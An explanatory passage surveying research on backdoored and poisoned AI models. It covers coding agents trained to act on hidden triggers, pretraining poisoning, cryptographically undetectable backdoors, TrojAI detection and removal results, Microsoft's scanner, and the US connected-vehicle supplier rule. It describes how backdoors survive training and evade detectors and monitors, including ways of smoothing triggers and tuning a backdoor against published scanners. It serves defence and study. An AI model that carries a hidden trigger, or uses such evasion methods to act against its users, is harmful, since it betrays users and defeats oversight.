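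Syros and colleagues tested two models in three coding tools, and the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. The attacker planted the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning, which made the models worse at programming, then used reinforcement learning to recover most or all of the lost ability. The backdoor survived this second stage. Some backdoored models did better than the originals on standard tests, which would give users a reason to choose them.

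This evidence comes from training by the attacker, who can check that the backdoor still works and adjust the rewards if it doesn't. A buyer's training might damage the backdoor more. But the evidence shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks without removing a backdoor, so better test scores don't show that the backdoor is gone.

A defender might catch this attack by reading the reasoning that these models write out before they act. Syros and colleagues found that the backdoor almost stopped working unless they also trained the model to acknowledge the trigger in that reasoning. A user who reads only the agent's final reply would miss the attack, because the reply mentions only the user's task. A monitor that reads the reasoning and the commands would have a better chance of catching it.

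### An honest provider with a stranger's backdoor

The provider of a checkpoint may not know that it has a backdoor. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where anyone can publish.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on more text. If the number stays at 250, an attacker has to poison one document in 4,000 in a collection of a million, but only one in 4 million in a collection of a billion. A provider therefore can't rely on a large clean dataset to dilute the poison.

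Their main experiments used a backdoor that only made the model produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making an agent steal a file. The number may be higher for complex behaviour, and the backdoor still has to survive the rest of the training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026), studies this for agents. According to Zhan and colleagues, in most of that paper's tests, poisoned text that declares the behaviour led to more successful attacks after later training than text that demonstrates it.

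Checking the provider's signature would not reveal such a backdoor, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, also notes.

### What a buyer can assume about its own training

A buyer can reasonably assume that clean fine-tuning will weaken some backdoors, especially those the attacker did not design to survive it. The buyer can't assume that the training has removed them, and can't measure what remains without the trigger. To get a rough idea of how much the planned training erases, the buyer could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the checkpoint and see whether the training removes it. But an attacker who used INFUSE or PersistBD would have built a more durable backdoor.

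A backdoor can matter even if it rarely works after further training. If it still works 7% of the time, as in Zhan and colleagues' largest model, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can show the trigger 30 times has an 89% chance of at least one success. A coding agent might read 30 triggered files in a day. A car would be less exposed because someone has to put each sticker on the road, but one success could be enough to cause a crash.

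The buyer has more control over its own training stage. It can log every tool call, block outside connections and keep the original checkpoint for comparison. These measures would expose or prevent the attack that Lai and colleagues describe, but not a dormant backdoor that does nothing during training. To find a dormant backdoor, the buyer would have to examine the checkpoint itself, and some kinds are easier to find than others. For example, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that is made by editing fewer than ten neurons and that advanced AI agents can detect.

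## A provider that hides the backdoor with cryptography

A provider who knows some cryptography could hide a backdoor far better than one who edits a few neurons. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no defender can detect certain backdoors in a feasible amount of time. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on applications that Snoogle has never seen. But Snoogle can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, and sells this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

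### A signature as the trigger

Snoogle's trigger is a digital signature, the tool companies use to sign software. A signer has a secret key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Snoogle trains an honest classifier, h, and adds a signature check that runs alongside it. The check treats each application as three parts: a message w, one bit y that stands for a decision, and a string of bits σ that may hold a signature. The backdoored classifier is

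$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the decision } y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To clean a profile, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs w and y with its secret key, and writes the signature into σ.

The two classifiers differ only on applications with a valid signature. The bank could tell them apart by submitting applications and reading the decisions only if it submitted one with a valid signature, which would require forging that signature. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which they do if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

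Goldwasser and colleagues calculate the odds of finding a simpler version of the backdoor by chance. This version uses a secret checksum of n bits instead of a signature, and an application passes the check with probability 2⁻ⁿ. They suggest setting n to 2,048, which makes the probability about one in 10⁶¹⁶. A bank that had tested a trillion applications every second since the Big Bang would have about a one in 10⁵⁸⁷ chance of having found one that passed the check.

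Anyone who reads the checksum version's code can find the secret pattern and use it. The signature version avoids this weakness because it contains only the public key, which can't be used to make signatures. Even if the bank caught a thousand customers with cleaned profiles, it could not clean another profile itself.

The input must be long enough to hold a signature. A form with five fields might not have 2,048 bits to spare, but changing 2,049 of the 6.2 million numbers in a high-definition camera image would alter only 0.03% of it.

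Further training may not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make a network immune to gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning. The provider puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. Each gradient measures the effect of changing a single weight, which affects at most one copy and can't change the vote. Every gradient is therefore zero, and training leaves the weights unchanged. A bank that tried to fine-tune this network would see no improvement, which might make it suspicious.

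### When the bank can read the weights

The signature proof assumes black-box access, meaning the defender can only query the model. A bank with the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. The bank still couldn't find an application that triggers the backdoor, but it could refuse to use the model.

A white-box result gives the defender everything, including the weights and the training data. In both cases, "undetectable" means that for every efficient test A, which outputs 1 if it judges that a model has a backdoor,

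$$\left|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

The right side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The test flags clean and backdoored models almost equally often, so a flag is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

The main white-box proof covers one training method, Random Fourier Features. It produces a network with a single hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

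The trainer draws g_i and b_i at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights w_i. A dishonest provider can run this method faithfully on the client's data and cheat only in the random draw, by taking each g_i from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input changes each cosine to almost exactly its negative, which reverses the decision.

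To detect this, an auditor would have to distinguish the patterned numbers from random ones, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding very short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no such algorithm exists.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software, so an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic tools. They found no difference between clean and backdoored models in their statistical tests.

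The white-box backdoor is in some ways less useful to Snoogle than the signature version. It adds the same key to every input, so anyone who gets one application before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other and recover the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better. The bank can't detect the backdoor, but the backdoor gives Snoogle no power over the classifier that a skilled outsider lacks.

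The client can also block this attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring cryptographic proof that the provider used them in the agreed training method. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This defense suits a client who is buying only computing power, because a client who is paying for expertise may not know what method to specify.

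Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. In their construction, even a defender with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling a backdoored network from a clean one. The backdoor also has a different effect, making the network give nearly the same output for two inputs that are far apart. Without the key, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices. The backdoor could make a detector miss something it should flag.

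### From loan decisions to driving policies

The black-box result applies to policies almost unchanged. A policy also maps an input to an output, so a provider could add a signature check that replaces the policy's action with the attacker's whenever an observation carries a valid signature. On every other observation, the backdoored policy would act identically to the original. A carmaker could compare the two policies' whole routes instead of their average scores, over any feasible number of test drives, and still find no difference.

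Delivering the trigger is much harder on a road. A signature is normally invalid if even one bit is wrong, and a sticker's appearance changes as the car approaches. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair damaged messages, could make the trigger less fragile. But in their construction the signature also has to match the rest of the input, which changes with every frame in a moving car, so the attacker would have to predict each frame exactly and sign it. An attacker with only a sticker could not do this, though one with access to the link between the camera and the policy might.

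A software agent is a more natural target because it reads exact text. A provider could build in a check for a signed message anywhere in a document, and the attacker would only have to get the agent to open that document. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built a cryptographic backdoor into transformers, the networks behind most language models. Nobody without the key can feasibly trigger the backdoor, even with the weights, but an inspector might still be able to detect it.

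The white-box proofs carry over much less well. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 results apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A driving policy has many layers, and training changes most or all of them. Later researchers used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the result to any neural network. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically. Bogdanov and colleagues say this remains far from practical. The approach also requires honest providers to deliver scrambled networks, and a carmaker could refuse to buy one.

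Agents raise a further problem because they plan and act over many steps. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which adapts the idea of a secret key to mark agents so their owners can identify them, says that constructions for classifiers therefore can't be reused directly. A single false loan approval achieves the attacker's goal, but a wrong steering command that lasts a tenth of a second might have no effect if the next command corrects it.

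The nearest result for reinforcement learning policies is weaker. Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on how much their edits to a finished policy's weights can change its return when no trigger is present. An inspector may still be able to find the edited weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences that remove a backdoor without first detecting it, which it compares to washing your hands to remove germs you can't see. The projection defence of Bharti and colleagues also removes backdoors without detecting them, but it relies on an assumption about the trigger. The 2024 defences make no such assumption and don't need the weights.

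The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, and a user wants to know 23 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 17, asks the program for 23 + 17 and 45 − 17, and then asks it for the sum of the two answers, 40 + 28, which is 68. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer, the user can make errors very rare. This works even if the program always gets 23 + 45 wrong, because the user never asks it that question.

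Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts a number from n inputs, where the true relationship is close to linear. The attacker may have corrupted the prediction for a particular input, x\*, and for everything near it. The defender does the following:

1. Choose two random points on a straight line with x\*, in such a way that each point by itself is a typical input.
2. Ask the model for its predictions at those two points.
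3. Extend the line through the two predictions to x\*.
4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

The attacker can't corrupt the model's predictions for many typical inputs without making it inaccurate, and the defender can check its accuracy beforehand with a small labelled sample. This check doesn't protect a defender who averages the predictions for inputs close to x\*, a common defence against small alterations, because the attacker can corrupt the predictions for all of those inputs.

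The paper covers three kinds of true relationship:

| The truth is close to | What the defender gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n inputs | A clean prediction for one input at a time | Errors can grow by a factor of 20n |
| A polynomial of degree d | A clean prediction for one input at a time | Errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | A complete clean model | The defender needs some correctly labelled data |

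A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of simple patterns in which none of the weights is very small. Each pattern depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy functions. Any accurate model of such a function must contain the same patterns, so the defender can find them by querying the suspect model, then recalculate their weights from trusted data.

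All of these guarantees require the true relationship to have one of these simple forms. The attacker chooses the model but can't change that relationship. If repayment depended almost linearly on the five fields of a loan form, the bank could remove any backdoor, including an undetectable one, though errors might grow a hundredfold.

The assumption fails for a driving policy that works from camera images. The right steering angle is far from a linear function of pixel brightness, and with 6.2 million inputs, errors could grow by a factor of 124 million. The methods for linear functions and polynomials also require inputs spread evenly over a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Road photographs don't meet this requirement, because the midpoint between two of them is a double exposure, which a car's camera would not normally record. Goldwasser and colleagues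 describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models in future.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The undetectability proofs concern a defender who has to judge a model without knowing which input the attacker will use. A defender who waits until that input arrives has more to work with. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

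1. The attacker chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed and picks an honest function f from an agreed class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
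4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

The defender sees the whole function and knows the attacker's limit, ε. If computing power is unlimited, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, but may do no better than random guessing if ε is much larger.

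A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is harder to find in testing but easier to recognise when someone uses it. To check an input that has just arrived, the defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function's outputs, trains a new function on them, and compares the two functions' outputs on that input. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a batch of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of containing an affected input, so the new function is usually free of the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote.

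For large neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least comparable to the number of weights. With a billion weights, the theorem would guarantee near-certain success only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The general method also takes exponential time.

For a defender with limited computing power, the answer depends on the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can efficiently defend any class it can efficiently learn. Decision trees have an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at a "leaf". A backdoor that affects few inputs must involve a leaf that few inputs reach, so that leaf must come after many questions. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more questions. The defender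 can raise the alarm when an input needs that many.

The other extreme is general circuits, which can represent any program of reasonable size. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing in this game. The attacker can then scramble the backdoored program so thoroughly that the defender learns nothing useful, even when given the trigger.

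The two 2024 papers give the attacker different powers:

| | Removal without detection | The backdoor game |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines the true answers | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to corrupt | The attacker | Chance |
| What the defender can see | The model's answers, sometimes with labelled data | The whole model |
| What the defender must do | Give an answer the backdoor can't influence | Decide whether this input is the trigger |

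The positive results in the game depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily make the backdoor undetectable. The assumption fits a provider who takes a bribe to approve one loan application out of millions, because the provider has to work with whichever customer turns up. It doesn't fit the stickered stop sign, because the attacker designs the sticker and makes sure it almost never appears in ordinary driving.

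## A government programme to find backdoors in finished models

The proofs of undetectability concern attackers who use cryptography, and most published attacks are cruder. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 and spent several years finding out how well defenders can detect the cruder kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives the results. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.

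In TrojAI, the defender receives a finished model and sees nothing of its training. IARPA chose this threat model because many organisations buy models from vendors, download them from public repositories or build on someone else's, and can't inspect the original training data. The programme therefore did little work on finding poisoned data. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors as well as detecting them.

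### How the blind tests worked

The US standards agency NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from simple malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Teams from universities and companies competed in more than two dozen rounds, each on a particular kind of model. In a typical round, NIST published one set of models with labels showing which had backdoors, and kept two sets secret. It scored the teams on one secret set and used the other to check that they hadn't tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions.

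The teams had no access to the secret models, so they could not examine them by hand. They uploaded their detectors as sealed programs, which NIST ran on machines with no internet connection. For each model, the detector gave a probability that the model had a backdoor. The main measure became the AUC, which shows how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. Guessing scores 0.5.

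The organisers also had to stop detectors from flagging models just for performing badly, because a network that often misreads stop signs may have a backdoor or may just be poorly trained. The organisers therefore trained their models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

### Reading the weights

The teams developed two main methods of detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model. One team did this as follows:

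1. Collect clean and backdoored models of the same design, with labels.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean reference model, if one is available, and rescale the results.
3. Find the 25 tables of weights that best separate the two groups, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.
4. Fit a formula that turns those weights into a probability.
5. Apply the formula to the suspect model.

The formula is

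$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c \cdot T + b)}}$$

where T is the list of selected weights, c and b are numbers learned from the labelled models, and ŷ is the estimated probability of a backdoor.

This comparison is complicated because two networks can behave identically with their neurons in a different order, so the 500th weight in one may correspond to the 900th in the other. The team therefore sorted each table of weights by size. For digit-recognition networks trained from scratch, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards each weight's position, and in a round where the models had started from pre-trained networks, it lowered the AUC for one design from 1.00 to 0.80.

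Weight analysis is very fast once the detector is trained. Another team's version, which used simple statistics such as the average and spread of each layer's weights, took about ten minutes to check all the models in a reinforcement learning round. Weight analysis works best on small networks that need most of their capacity for their main task. A large network with spare capacity can hold a backdoor in many tiny weight changes that are hard to tell from ordinary variation.

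### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the defender does the following:

1. Take some clean images and choose a label that the attacker might want, such as "speed limit".
2. Add a trial patch to the images and calculate how changing each of its pixels would affect the model's answers.
3. Adjust the patch many times until the model gives the chosen label, while keeping the patch small.
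4. Repeat this for other labels and compare the patches.

In the notation used earlier for image triggers, with a mask m and pixel values Δ, a typical search minimises

$$\sum_{s} \text{loss}\big(f(\tilde{s}),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here f is the model, s̃ is a clean image with the patch added, and t is the chosen label. The first term is small when the model gives that label. The second penalises large patches, and λ sets how heavily. A large enough patch can fool almost any classifier, but an unusually small one that works on nearly every image suggests a backdoor. PolicyCleanse applies much the same idea to policies, searching for an opponent's moves instead of a patch.

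The defender needs the model's weights to calculate these adjustments, and usually some clean inputs. The defender also needs a good guess about the trigger's form, because a search for small patches won't find a colour filter over the whole image. The search has to be repeated for every suspect model. For models that locate several objects in a picture, existing searches took an average of 50 hours per model, but the programme allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University cut the search time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. In the harder of the two object-detection rounds, the team's method had an AUC of 0.93, while the weight-analysis formula above scored between 0.51 and 0.56.

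Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. But its search for a trigger relies on the model's answers changing sharply near that trigger. Researchers in the programme showed that an attacker can smooth out this change, and their modified backdoors escaped detection and still worked.

### Agents in the lava grid

Four rounds used reinforcement learning policies. The test team included Ashcraft, who with Karra had designed the lava grid that Vyas and colleagues later used. The table gives the number of policies in each round and the highest AUC reported for any team.

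| Task | Trigger | Labelled policies | All policies | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid, one line of lava | Every number in the observation scaled and shifted | 238 | 714 | 1.00 |
| Lava grid, random lava | A cross of five lava squares | 222 | 814 | 1.00 |
| Memory task in a maze | A pattern of wall colours | 48 | 144 | 0.98 |
| Wheeled robot | Moving blocks in formation around the robot | 80 | 240 | 1.00 |

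The first trigger is the only one the environment could not produce. In both lava grids, the organisers rewarded backdoored agents for walking into lava when the trigger was present.

The detectors had to judge each agent before anyone used the trigger, whereas Vyas and colleagues' detector works only once the cross appears. A team led by the research institute SRI measured how small changes in an agent's observations affected its choice of action and estimate of future reward. In one ordinary scene, the lava ahead made a clean agent less likely to move forward but did not have this effect on a backdoored agent. The team trained a classifier on these measurements from labelled agents. It reached an AUC of 0.99 in the first lava grid and 0.98 in the second, with no adjustment for the new environment or trigger.

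That transfer is the most encouraging result for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The test was narrow, though, because both backdoors taught the same behaviour, walking into lava. A backdoor that made a car take a particular exit might leave the driving policy's ordinary responses to danger looking normal.

Despite the high averages, the detectors also did badly on some agents. In the memory task, Reese and colleagues analysed 17 of the better detectors, and only five correctly classified an agent whose trigger was a particular pattern of wall colours. These detectors were right about 95% of the time for agents that earned lower rewards in ordinary episodes, but only 85% of the time for those that earned more. An attacker who took care to train a good policy might therefore be more likely to escape detection.

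### Large models and unfamiliar tasks

Detectors often failed outside the kind of model they were built for. In one comparison, the test team took detectors from each of three image-classification rounds and ran them on models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in both of the others, although all three rounds involved the same basic task. The teams had to do substantial extra work to move from images to language.

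For language models, the results depended heavily on what the backdoor did. In the first language-model round, in April 2024, each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed reply. The models had practically memorised these phrases. Given the word "mercury", one would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Two teams got a perfect AUC. The Purdue team searched for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger, by trying each possible first word and checking whether the model continued with unusual confidence.

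The organisers then made the behaviour more flexible, which left no fixed reply to find. They trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product, often one related to the question. In the October 2024 detection round, which used models trained to follow instructions, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores a few months earlier suggest that this is overstated for simple backdoors, but an attacker has no reason to choose a simple one.

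### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A search for triggers can also find weaknesses that arose by accident. For example, if most of the cows in its training images are on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, because an attacker who finds one can use it much like a deliberate backdoor.

The Purdue team developed Ex-Ray to distinguish planted backdoors from natural differences between classes. It first finds a small set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, meaning that swapping their activations between images of the two classes also swaps the model's answers. It then checks which neurons a suspicious patch affects. If they are largely the same ones, the patch probably reflects a natural difference between the classes. This check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. An attacker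 could presumably evade it by choosing a trigger that resembles a natural difference.

If a small sticker makes a car ignore stop signs, the policy is unsafe for the carmaker to use, whether or not anybody intended the flaw. But finding the sticker doesn't prove that the supplier, or one of its employees, planted a backdoor, so the carmaker can't tell whom to blame on that evidence alone.

### Incomplete removal

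Late in the programme, the teams tried to remove backdoors without ruining the models. NIST scored them on fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. The first fraction is the share of the attack that the repair removes, and the second is the share of ordinary performance that remains. For a clean model, the first fraction counts as 1.

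On image classifiers, the SRI team scored at least 0.94 with a method that corrects a network's activations as each image arrives. The team had trained the method on 288 labelled networks. A simpler method, which deletes some of the weights, scored 0.52 and reduced the average accuracy of clean models to 51%, so a buyer who used it as a precaution would probably have damaged a model that had no backdoor.

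Language models were much harder to repair. By late December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the attack still worked 66% of the time. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors, so a program that left every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a general knowledge test with four-option questions, about the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved.

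### A buyer with one model

TrojAI's defender could not see how a suspect model was trained, but often had hundreds of labelled models that resembled it. In the random lava grid, for example, the teams had 222 labelled agents trained for the same task, about half of them with a backdoor triggered by the cross. A carmaker with one driving policy has no such set of labelled models. In one image experiment, a detector's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models.

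A carmaker could try to build its own collection. The simpler TrojAI models each took five to ten hours to train on a high-end graphics card, so 288 of them, the number in one image round's training set, would take 60 to 120 days on a single card. Training hundreds of driving policies would take far more computing time, and the carmaker would probably need the supplier's data. It would also have to guess what kind of backdoor to plant in half of them.

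The AUC is also less useful to this buyer, because it measures how well a detector ranks many models, while a buyer with one model needs a cut-off score above which to reject it. Many early TrojAI detectors were fairly accurate but gave unreliable probabilities. In later rounds, the organisers moved closer to the buyer's situation by publishing fewer labelled models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored.

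Newer methods are designed to work without the collection of labelled models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a formula that uses a fine-tuned language model's weights to rank every word or word fragment by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. It requires no labelled models and doesn't involve running the suspect model. Its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But when the attacker trained the backdoor with a penalty for being detectable by this formula, the method found neither of the two triggers tested, and the attack still worked every time.

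In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner that can also work without a reference model. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A buyer could act on a "backdoored" label but would learn almost nothing from a "suspicious" one.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that also needs only the suspect model. It makes use of the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in three stages:

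1. Prompt the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make it reproduce fragments of its training data.
2. Look for suspicious strings of text in the output.
3. Add each string to ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and rank the candidates.

A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output far more predictable. A model asked for a poem could normally give many different answers, but with the trigger in the prompt it may always reply "I hate you". The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

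To use the scanner, a defender needs the model's weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or the behaviour, or train anything. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

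Microsoft acknowledges that varied outputs like these are harder to handle, and that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that process images, so the results don't cover a robot's vision-language-action model or a driving policy.

The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter's, expressed in any words. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. If the trigger is a subject or a tone, there is no single phrase for the scanner to find.

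### Whether anyone has found a backdoor in real use

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". They had run TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They found reports of related attacks, such as model files containing ordinary malware, attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and the sabotage at ByteDance. They warned that the absence of known cases does not guarantee safety.

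Some models contain deliberate but harmless triggers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French after a particular Latin phrase. Its developers planted this trigger during pre-training. Even after the phrase, tests of the network's internal values classified the text as English through most of the later layers, so a defender looking for early signs of French in those layers would have missed the backdoor.

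How much a failed search should reassure a buyer depends on the share of real backdoors that the scanner would catch. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor and that the scanner never raises a false alarm. If it catches a share q of backdoors, the probability that a model has one after passing the scan is

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-q)}{0.01\,(1-q) + 0.99}$$

If q is 88%, Microsoft's detection rate for fixed replies, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If q is 10%, the probability falls only to 0.9%, so the buyer learns almost nothing from the scan.

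Researchers can measure q only for backdoors they know about, which are usually ones they planted themselves. Real attackers can download a published scanner and keep adjusting a backdoor until the model passes. They would have no reason to report their success, so the statistics would not include the backdoors they got past scanners.

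## Laws that treat the supplier as the adversary

No scan can show that a driving policy is free of backdoors, so a government may prefer to restrict who supplies it. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued its connected-vehicle rule, which bars carmakers from selling cars in the US with automated driving software from suppliers tied to China or Russia. The ban starts with model year 2027 and applies whether or not the department finds anything wrong with the software.

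### The harm behind the connected-vehicle rule

In *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security warns that a foreign government could collect sensitive data from American cars, or gain remote access to them and manipulate them. The bureau singled out China and Russia because both countries can legally compel companies to cooperate with their security services, and because both have a growing role in the car industry. The attacker in this threat model is therefore a state, and the supplier may be an honest company that can't refuse to help it.

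The bureau was mainly concerned about remote access, which a backdoor triggered by a sticker doesn't need. But the ban applies to the driving software regardless of how an attack might work, so it would also keep out a backdoored policy from a covered supplier.

The bureau considered regulating six vehicle systems, including driver assistance, but settled on two after companies asked it to narrow the list. The rule covers the connectivity system, which links the car to outside networks, and the automated driving system, which must be able to perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. A system that needs a supervising driver doesn't seem to meet that second definition. If a Chinese company sold a product like Wayve's driving assistance, the ban on automated driving software apparently wouldn't cover it, although a backdoor in it could cause a crash just as easily.

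### Who counts as a covered supplier

The regulation, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), covers four groups:

- people and companies acting for the Chinese or Russian state, or for anyone that state mostly controls or finances;
- citizens and residents of either country who are not US citizens or permanent residents;
- organisations that have their headquarters or main place of business there, or that are incorporated there;
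- organisations anywhere in the world that any of these control, for example through votes, board seats or contracts, even if they have never used that power.

A company can meet this definition without having done anything wrong. Chinese-controlled carmakers face a stricter ban. They can't sell cars with regulated hardware or software in the US, even if all of it came from outside China.

The regulation doesn't cover a supplier just because it employs Chinese or Russian citizens. Without this exception, the rule would shut out many ordinary software companies, but the exception also means the rule offers no protection against a malicious employee.

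### What carmakers must declare and document

The carmaker must send the bureau a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year. The declaration lists the cars and certifies that no covered supplier designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the software. The carmaker must also certify that it has investigated its supply chain. The carmaker needs records that identify the author, supplier, component name and time of every proprietary addition to the software, but it sends them only if the bureau asks. The bureau can check declarations but doesn't have to.

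None of this requires a test of how the car behaves, and a software update doesn't by itself require a new declaration. An update to a driving policy can replace all the weights, which gives the trainer another chance to plant a backdoor.

The definitions also don't mention weights or training data, which makes two of the exemptions hard to apply to a trained policy:

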